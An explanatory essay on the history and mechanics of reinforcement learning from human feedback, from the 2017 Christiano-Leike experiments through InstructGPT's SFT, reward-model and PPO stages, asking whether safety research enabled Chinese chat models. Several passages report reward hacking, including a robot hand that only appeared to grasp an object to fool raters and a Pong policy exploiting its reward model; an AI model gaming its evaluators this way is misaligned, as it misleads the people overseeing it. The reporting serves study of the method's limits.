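# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from alignment research to Chinese chat models

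## What separates a chat assistant from a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, citing AI safety as a main reason. In 2022 OpenAI made it the last stage in training InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions and the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. From 2023 Chinese developers used the method, or parts of it, in their own chat models, including ChatGLM, Baichuan, Qwen and DeepSeek.

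That sequence suggests that research meant to make AI safe gave China its chat assistants. Whether it did depends a good deal on what a language model is like without RLHF and what RLHF adds.

### The base model

A language model computes how likely each possible next token, a word or part of one, is to follow a given stretch of text. Developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model that has had only this training, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is called a base model.

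A base model continues its prompt but does not always answer it. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, gives the example of the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3's continuation began "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

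GPT-3 was doing what it was trained to do, which was to predict how a text would continue. On a web page, a request like that one may well appear in a list of similar requests (a worksheet for teachers, say), so more requests are a reasonable prediction. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described GPT-3 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, made the same point in general terms. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and making a model bigger does not inherently make it better at following instructions in this way.

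A base model can contain the fact a user wants without treating the prompt as something to answer and stopping afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by a researcher who has trained many open models, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It immediately supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

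Users can work around this by including a few questions and their answers in the prompt, so that the most likely continuation of a new question is another answer. GPT-3's customers often wrote prompts like this, with uneven results.

### Training on example answers

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to a collection of prompts, written by people or another model. Developers put each prompt and answer into a fixed layout, with special markers showing where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins. They then train the model on next-token prediction as before, except that only the answer's tokens count towards the training signal. The model therefore learns to produce replies rather than users' questions, and it also learns to produce the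 marker that ends a reply.

This takes surprisingly little data, at least for ordinary conversation. According to Lambert, human-written collections of about 10,000 examples were as good as any available to open developers soon after ChatGPT's release. Around a million prompts is now more common, and other models write most of the answers.

At each token, SFT pushes the model towards one particular answer, without showing which other answers would have been nearly as good and which would have been terrible. It also needs somebody who can produce a good answer. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that example answers vary in quality and often fail to capture finer preferences. RLHF trains the model on whole answers, including bad ones. The people giving feedback only have to recognise the better of two answers, which for many tasks is much easier than writing a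 good one.

OpenAI believed that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the training used less than 2% of the compute and data that had gone into the base model, which left little room to teach anything new. Lambert holds a version of this view, which he calls elicitation, and gives an example of how much post-training can elicit. The Allen Institute released a small model called OLMoE and later a second version in which it changed little besides the post-training. The average score on a set of common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

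Lambert does not think the view holds everywhere. DeepSeek spent about 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on the base model, and developers have since greatly increased the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning. With that much training, "unlocking" is no longer clearly a good description, though it seems roughly right for the chat models of 2023. Zhipu, Alibaba, Baichuan and DeepSeek all trained their own base models, so if post-training mostly draws out what a base model contains, a large part of their assistants' quality was in place before any training on preference data.

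### Policy, reward and the training loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Lambert's smallest example is a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment it reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings. The training algorithm then makes the choices that led to more reward more likely, and after many rounds the thermostat arrives at something like "heater on below 70, off above".

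For a language model, the policy is the model itself, treated as a rule for choosing outputs. The situation is a prompt x, the action is a complete answer y, and the reward r(x, y) is one number for the whole answer. Training adjusts the policy to make the average reward as high as possible across prompts and the answers it produces for them. The policy starts as a capable model, normally one that has been through SFT, rather than at random like the thermostat's. Some of its early attempts are therefore already decent, which gives trial and error a chance of working.

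The reward, r, is hard to define. No instrument can measure whether an explanation suits a six-year-old in the way a thermometer can measure whether a room is warm enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer can write a formula over the robot's sensor readings that roughly captures a clean table, but a robot that learns to score well on it may still leave a table that people wouldn't call clean.

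RLHF replaces the formula with a second network, the reward model. People judge which of two outputs is better, and the reward model learns from these preference comparisons to score any output. The training loop then runs without people. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. InstructGPT and the first Chinese systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this last step. The score is still an estimate of what people like, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

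RLHF is only one kind of reinforcement learning used on language models. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the reward can come from an automatic check of the final answer instead of human judgment. This is called a verifiable reward. People also use the term "RLHF" loosely. A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 retrospective by Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, complained that some writers mean only PPO against a reward model while others include any training signal from human reviewers. The most useful definition is between those two, and says that RLHF trains a policy to score well on a reward model fitted to human preference comparisons. It leaves the choice of algorithm open but excludes simply fine-tuning a model on the outputs that reviewers rated highest.

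### The laboratories and companies

OpenAI, in San Francisco, made GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Half of the 2017 paper's authors worked on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, used RLHF in its Claude models and published a good deal about how it did so.

In China, Zhipu AI grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and built ChatGLM with researchers there. It now trades internationally as Z.ai, and its newest model, GLM-5.4, came out in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models. Wang Xiaochuan, who earlier founded the search company Sogou, started Baichuan in April 2023. DeepSeek, a hedge fund offshoot in Hangzhou, became famous abroad in January 2025 with R1.

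### What "decisive" would mean

Was safety-motivated research the decisive source of Chinese chat assistants? "Decisive" runs together at least three questions, and they call for different evidence.

The first question is whether Chinese teams trained their assistants with RLHF. We can mostly answer this from a team's technical report, if it has published one. The second is how much of the assistants' quality came from RLHF. To answer it, we need to compare the same model before and after the RLHF stage. If we instead compared a base model with a finished assistant, as with the question about the president in 2006, we would also credit RLHF with everything that SFT did. The third is whether Chinese teams would soon have had RLHF, or something as good, without the safety researchers. No experiment can settle that, so we have to rely on historical evidence about who else was working on similar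 ideas and how well the substitutes performed.

Even if Chinese teams used RLHF, safety research may not have been decisive. A team might run RLHF as its final stage because OpenAI did, and gain only a few points on a benchmark. Or it might gain a great deal from a method that another laboratory would have published a year later. Safety research was decisive in a meaningful sense only if Chinese teams used the method, got much of their assistants' quality from it, and would have waited a long time for an equivalent.

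Even a team that never used a reward model could get some of the benefit of RLHF indirectly, through a form of distillation in which it trains its own model on answers copied from ChatGPT.

Saying that a substitute would have come "soon" leaves open how much the safety researchers changed the outcome. They hardly changed it if the substitute would have come within months, but they changed it a lot if it would have taken five years. Work can have an effect even if its result was inevitable. A reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that making things happen sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

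### Motive and effect

Here, research counts as safety-motivated if its stated aim was to make AI systems do what people intend, however it was later used. The 2017 work fits this definition fairly clearly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) opens by calling the method a step towards safe AI systems, on the grounds that a slightly misstated goal can lead to dangerous behaviour, and presents it as typical of the company's safety team's work. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), gives the same reason.

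Neither laboratory had a chatbot on the market in 2017, so there is less reason to doubt their stated aims than if they had been selling one. Safety was not the only motive, however. The paper by Christiano and colleagues begins with the point that many tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and that solving this problem would make reinforcement learning more widely useful. The concern about misaligned systems comes a paragraph later.

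InstructGPT is a more mixed case. It was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, and OpenAI called it the first application of that research to its product. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI had an alignment problem with its sole commercial product. A model that answers a request with more requests fails to do what its user intended, and it is also hard to sell. The work counts as safety-motivated by the definition above, but people at OpenAI almost certainly saw its commercial value too.

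Much of what goes into a chat assistant did not come from safety research. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design under all these models, for language processing. PPO was a general-purpose algorithm. Language researchers at Google and elsewhere separately developed training on written instructions. Even learning from preferences predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues say that others had considered the basic approach before and that their main contribution was to scale it up. So even if assistants use RLHF, safety researchers deserve only part of the credit for it.

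Research intended to improve safety can make a product easier to sell, and can even make it more dangerous. OpenAI warned that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, because it will follow harmful instructions too. The commercial result is also not evidence that the researchers were insincere about safety. A Chinese company could adopt RLHF to compete with ChatGPT without having any view on AI safety, as long as the method worked and was described clearly enough to copy.

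## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Three researchers at OpenAI (Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) and three at DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg) wrote the 2017 paper that gave RLHF its modern form. They thought a broader safety concern, that the objectives of AI systems may not match human values, stemmed from the problem of the robot that scores well but leaves the table dirty. They associated this concern with Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, among others.

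A goal that anyone can recognise may still be hard to write as a formula. OpenAI gave the example of a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula that multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor based on its height, its backward slide and the effort in its joints. The robot trained with this formula did flip, but much less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

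People can sometimes avoid writing a reward by demonstrating the task. An algorithm can then imitate them or infer a reward from what they did (inverse reinforcement learning). Demonstrations don't help much when a robot's body is nothing like a human's. Someone could instead watch the robot and score everything it does, but reinforcement learning with large neural networks needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues had to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude, so they trained a reward model to replace the person most of the time.

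In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano called this method "the most basic thing you can do", and he didn't regard it as the best possible one. He said he liked how clearly it exposed its main assumption, that a person can tell which of two attempts at a task is better. He thought researchers would need something else for tasks where people can't tell and hope that the AI will help them find out.

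### Acting, comparing and refitting

Training consists of three processes that run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible. In the second, a person picks the better clip from each pair of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. The third refits the reward model to the comparisons people have made so far, and the policy continues training with the updated rewards. The researchers used existing reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C for Atari video games and TRPO for simulated robots, with almost unchanged settings.

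Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds over a typical pair and could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers told them to choose the clip in which better things happened, and defined "better" for each task. For Hopper, the robot's centre should move to the right, and height broke ties. For the Atari games, the contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. The contractors didn't have to invent the goal, because the researchers had already put much of it into a sentence or two of English, which is much easier than writing a formula.

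The researchers also tried to keep the policy from learning the goal in other ways. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. The standard robot tasks end an attempt when the robot falls over, which shows that falling is bad, so they removed those endings.

### From choices to numbers

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, but a comparison only shows which clip a person preferred. Training the reward model means finding scores that fit people's choices.

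The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, based on what the policy observed and did. Add up these rewards over each clip and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then:

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

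Suppose the totals are 3 and 2. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between the totals matters. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and the researchers shifted and rescaled the rewards to a standard range before training the policy on them.

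People also press the wrong key at a fairly steady rate, however obvious the answer is. The formula above doesn't account for this, because its chance of a "wrong" answer shrinks to almost nothing as the gap between the clips grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the example, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. It can't rise above 95%, however large the gap.

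To fit the reward model, they minimised the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities fits what actually happened:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the person preferred clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are one half. The researchers discarded "can't tell" answers. In the example, before allowing for random answers, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip, as predicted, and 1.31 if the person picks the second. A surprising answer changes the reward model more than an expected one. The allowance for random answers limits this effect, so an accidental answer does less damage. With a gap of 10 between the totals, a single contrary answer would add 10 to the loss under the plain formula but only about 3 with the allowance.

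A single comparison doesn't show which moment of a clip was good, so the reward model can only learn this from many clips that share some moments and differ in others. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. The researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results on the robot tasks with single frames. They chose roughly the shortest clips that people could follow without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

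The researchers asked people for comparisons instead of scores, and found that people gave much more consistent comparisons. They also tested both kinds of signal with a program in place of the person, which removed human inconsistency. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better than learning from the true reward totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

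Noisy answers remain a weak point. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO and tested it, along with a newer method, on four simulated robot tasks with various kinds of artificial teacher. Both methods learned fairly well from a teacher who always preferred the clip with more true reward. They often did poorly when the teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, about twice the error rate that Christiano and colleagues had allowed for on clear-cut pairs. They also often did poorly with a teacher who chose at random with exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The formula described that teacher perfectly, so the problem can't have been a wrong theory of how people choose. When the number of comparisons is limited, noise can seriously impair learning even if the model has the right form.

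### Choosing which clips to show

In most experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled outputs. To choose which comparisons to ask people for, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most, because answers about those pairs seemed likely to be the most informative.

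The researchers called their measure of disagreement a crude approximation, and on some tasks the policy did better when they chose the pairs at random. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had also found, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, that the benefit of choosing questions carefully depended on the task. To teach a simulated car to rock its way up a steep hill, they needed more than 500 random questions to match 50 carefully chosen ones, because random questions tended to show two nearly identical clips. For balancing a bicycle, choosing the questions carefully made hardly any difference.

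### Results on robots and games

The main tests used tasks that already had a reward. The researchers hid this reward from the policy and used it only to grade the results. As baselines, they trained other policies directly on the true reward, and others on "synthetic" comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

Eight of the tasks involved simple robots, such as a hopper, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward, although progress was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. The researchers guessed that the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes a task easier to learn. Human comparisons were between half as efficient as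 synthetic ones and equally efficient, depending on the task. The ant was an exception, because people had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this worked better than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

The seven Atari games were harder, since the policy had to learn from screen images. People made 5,500 comparisons per game. On most games, these worked about as well as the same number of synthetic comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. Policies trained on synthetic comparisons matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, took longer to reach that level on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human feedback, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

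In Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on people's choices beat the one that the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A policy that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from, but people tended to favour clips in which the car was getting closer to passing another. Leike and colleagues called the Enduro result superhuman. They also described the failures more bluntly than the paper did, writing that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout.

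These results are encouraging but not very precise. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. One author supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks because time was short, and one contractor's irregular hours made progress on Hopper uneven. Amodei said that the results were limited to very simple environments, according to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

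The experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time per task, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues give the figure as about 0.1% in their conference abstract. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing, while five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would cost roughly $36. They concluded that there was already little to gain from reducing the feedback further, but Leike and colleagues thought the number of comparisons would have to fall before anyone could use the method on real problems.

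The method is only really useful where no reward exists, so the researchers also taught three new behaviours. One was the backflip, for which the policy trained for about 70 simulated hours. They also used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, the policy learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background scenery disrupted its driving. These results are weaker evidence than the benchmark results because the researchers gave all the feedback themselves and judged success by watching the videos. Success at the backflip was easy to judge, however, and the robot repeatedly landed upright.

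### Why people had to keep watching

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons first, fitting the reward model once and then training the policy without further human input. This would have been more convenient, but it worked badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally forever.

Early clips show an untrained policy moving more or less at random. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Some of its predictions will be too high, and reinforcement learning then steers the policy towards those situations. Without new comparisons, the mistake goes uncorrected. Leike and colleagues described this as reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. When people keep comparing clips during training, they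 soon see any strange new behaviour and can mark it down.

In the main experiments, the researchers therefore spread the questions out over training. On the robot tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy at the start and the rest at a gradually falling rate. Fitting a reward model once and then training a policy against it for a long time carries the risk the researchers were trying to avoid.

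New comparisons don't help if the person misjudges what the clip shows. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the people giving feedback approved. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. But the method is still limited as a safety technique, because it replaces a reward that an engineer specified wrongly with one based on what looks good to a person, and a policy can exploit either.

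### What the method owed to earlier research

Much of this existed before 2017. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas had people train software by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Their system modeled the person's approval and chose the action it predicted the person would approve of most. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), the system learned to clear an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) repeated the test with nine trainers and reached about 66 lines. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they had learned nothing by the third game. At least a quarter of the trainers couldn't program.

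By 2009 ordinary people had already taught a machine through a learned model of their judgements. Those judgements were approvals of individual actions, and the system chose actions only for the immediate approval it predicted. The 2017 policies were instead trained to maximise total predicted reward over time, as is normal in reinforcement learning.

Researchers began using comparisons around 2011. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues were thinking of medicine, where ordinary reinforcement learning requires someone to assign a number to a patient's death. Their algorithm instead ranked the possible actions in a given situation. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag were thinking of robot swarms. An engineer may know what the whole swarm should do without knowing what reward to give each robot, but can still say which of two performances was better. Their 2011 paper, *Preference-Based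 Policy Learning*, tested this approach with one robot in a maze and with two robots that interacted.

Their next paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), uses a loop very much like the one from 2017. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the algorithm refits its estimate of what the expert likes and looks for a better policy. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for the car on the hill and for choosing drug doses in a simulated cancer treatment, although a program supplied the rankings. Wilson and colleagues, also in 2012, cut the demonstrations down to clips, which are easier to judge, and chose questions by looking for disagreement between candidate policies. Their expert was also a program. In 2014, *Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, added a model of the user's mistakes. It listed the Luce-Shepard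 rule among the usual ways to describe noisy preferences, and the 2017 formula is a special case of that rule.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson's.

They counted the increase in scale as their own contribution, and it was large. The policies in *APRIL* were small networks that took in two numbers, such as the position and speed of the car, and *APRIL* estimated the expert's taste as a weighted sum of simple features of the behaviour. The Atari policies took in four screen images at a time, or 28,224 pixel values, and a neural network had to learn people's preferences from the same pixels. Showing short clips rather than whole performances also saved a lot of time, so the 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less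 than ten times as much human time.

Scaling up the method also took new engineering. A reward model that keeps changing can destabilize the policy's training, and a neural network can fit a few hundred comparisons perfectly but predict other comparisons badly. The ensemble, the continuous refitting and the measures against overfitting were meant to address such problems. Christiano and colleagues said they gave the first evidence that learning from preferences could work economically with state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. That seems fair, though earlier groups had worked on the idea for practical reasons that had little to do with aligning advanced AI, so someone without a safety motive might well have scaled it up eventually.

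## The three training stages of InstructGPT

Christiano wanted to move from robots to language models, which he considered the most important place to study RLHF. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype with an LSTM, an older kind of network than the transformer. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about that time and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

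### Cheerful stories and Reddit summaries

That project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One task was to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. People saw four continuations and picked the best. Once the model had been trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its continuations over those of the original model 86% to 88% of the time. For cheerfulness, they also preferred its continuations 77% of the time over those of a model trained to get high scores from an automatic classifier of product reviews.

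Summarising was harder. After 60,000 choices, the policy mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The hired judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even more. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Some judges may also have checked for copying because it was quick. They agreed with the researchers on which of four outputs was best only about 40% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The policy had learned what its judges rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

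Collecting judgements continuously during training, as in 2017, made bad labels harder to catch, because they were already in use by the time anyone noticed them. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model, and training the policy against it before collecting more.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carefully trained contractors to judge which of two summaries was better, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their judgements. The contractors ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. The policy was a GPT-3-style model that had first learned to imitate the summaries Reddit users write of their own posts. The researchers fitted a reward model to comparisons between summaries, then trained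 the policy against it with PPO. They released 64,832 of the comparisons.

People preferred the summaries of an RLHF policy with 1.3 billion parameters (1.3B) to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was only 43%. That is fairly good evidence for RLHF, since the larger model had at least been through SFT on the same task. But the RLHF policies also wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models at 6.7B. Contractors had spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the researchers couldn't afford to have people write an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries. So the experiment didn't test whether the same money spent on SFT would have done as well.

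Both teams gave safety as one of their reasons. Ziegler and colleagues called the work important for both capability and safety, and Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they mainly wanted to get machine learning systems to match their designers' preferences. Christiano thought the 2020 result looked ready for use in products. Some of the team began working on that, and the effort, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, became InstructGPT.

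### Stage one: example answers

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, and customers could try models on a web page called the Playground. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to train on customers' real requests, but customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions because it didn't follow them well. The researchers therefore asked contractors to write the first prompts. They trained an early model on the contractors' answers and released it in early 2021. Most of the data for the later stages came from the prompts that customers then sent to this model in the Playground.

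| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Sent by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Nearly half of the customers' requests were for writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were general questions, 11% were for ideas and 8% were chat. At least 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

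OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them with a test of how well they recognised sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they answered delicate prompts. Of the 19 who completed a survey, most were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the preferences of the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not to "human values" in general. They asked the contractors to judge how helpful, truthful and harmless answers were, adapting criteria from a 2021 paper by Anthropic. The contractors prioritised helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

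In SFT, the model went through the example answers 16 times. After the first pass it was already getting worse at predicting answers it hadn't seen, which is normally a reason to stop, but people preferred the answers of models that had trained for longer. The researchers chose the final SFT model by its score from the reward model, so even this stage used a little preference data.

### Stage two: rankings and the reward model

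To collect comparisons faster, the researchers had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. For example, ranking four answers in the order A, B, C, D shows that A beat B, C and D, that B beat C and D, and that C beat D, which makes six comparisons. Nine answers give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before the researchers dropped ties.

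Comparisons from the same ranking share answers, so when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer could appear as many as eight times in a single pass through the data, and the reward model overfitted. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. This also took much less computation, because the reward model had to score each answer only once.

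For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The researchers averaged this over all the pairs in a ranking. This is the Bradley-Terry formula used in 2017 in different notation, since σ(R₁ − R₂) equals exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]. The reward model now gives one score to the whole answer instead of adding up rewards for each moment, and the formula no longer allows for 10% of choices being random. The zero point is again arbitrary, and the researchers set it so that the contractors' example answers scored 0 on average.

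The reward model was a GPT-3-style language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. OpenAI used a 6B reward model for policies of every size, including the 175B one. A 175B reward model could fit the comparisons better, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In a test with five groups of contractors, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models probably couldn't have become much more accurate without more consistent judgements to learn from.

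### Stage three: PPO

In the last stage, the policy generated about 256,000 answers to customers' prompts, roughly eight per prompt, in 500 batches of 512.

An answer may be hundreds of tokens long, but the reward model gives only one score, at the end. To estimate which tokens helped, PPO uses a value model, another network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. If the value model predicts 0.5 after the first sentence and 1.1 after the second, the second sentence probably improved the answer. The advantage is the difference between the actual outcome and the value model's prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. InstructGPT's value model began as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had found it best to keep the value model separate from the policy, because otherwise the value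 model's early updates could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

The size of each update also matters. The advantages come from answers that the policy wrote before the update, and they become less reliable as the policy changes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wrote that taking several steps on the same batch with a simple algorithm often led to destructively large changes. TRPO, which Christiano and colleagues had used for their robots, puts a strict limit on each change but is complicated to run. PPO gets a similar effect with a small change to the objective. Let q be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and let A be its advantage. PPO then maximises the average of:

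min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any value of q outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 10%. If the token turned out well, raising its probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the token turned out badly, the improvement stops once its probability falls to 8%. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. For example, if the policy has raised a bad token's probability to 15%, the minimum keeps the full penalty in the objective, so training pushes the probability back down.

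Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping has stayed in use. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes it as an approximation to TRPO's limit that takes little compute.

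PPO takes a lot of computing resources at this scale. OpenAI needed the policy, the reward model, the value model and a frozen copy of the initial policy.

### The KL penalty

The frozen copy is there for the KL penalty. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update, but hundreds of small updates can still take it a long way from where it started. The KL penalty charges the policy for its total drift:

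R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the frozen starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. PPO trains on R instead of r. InstructGPT used β = 0.02.

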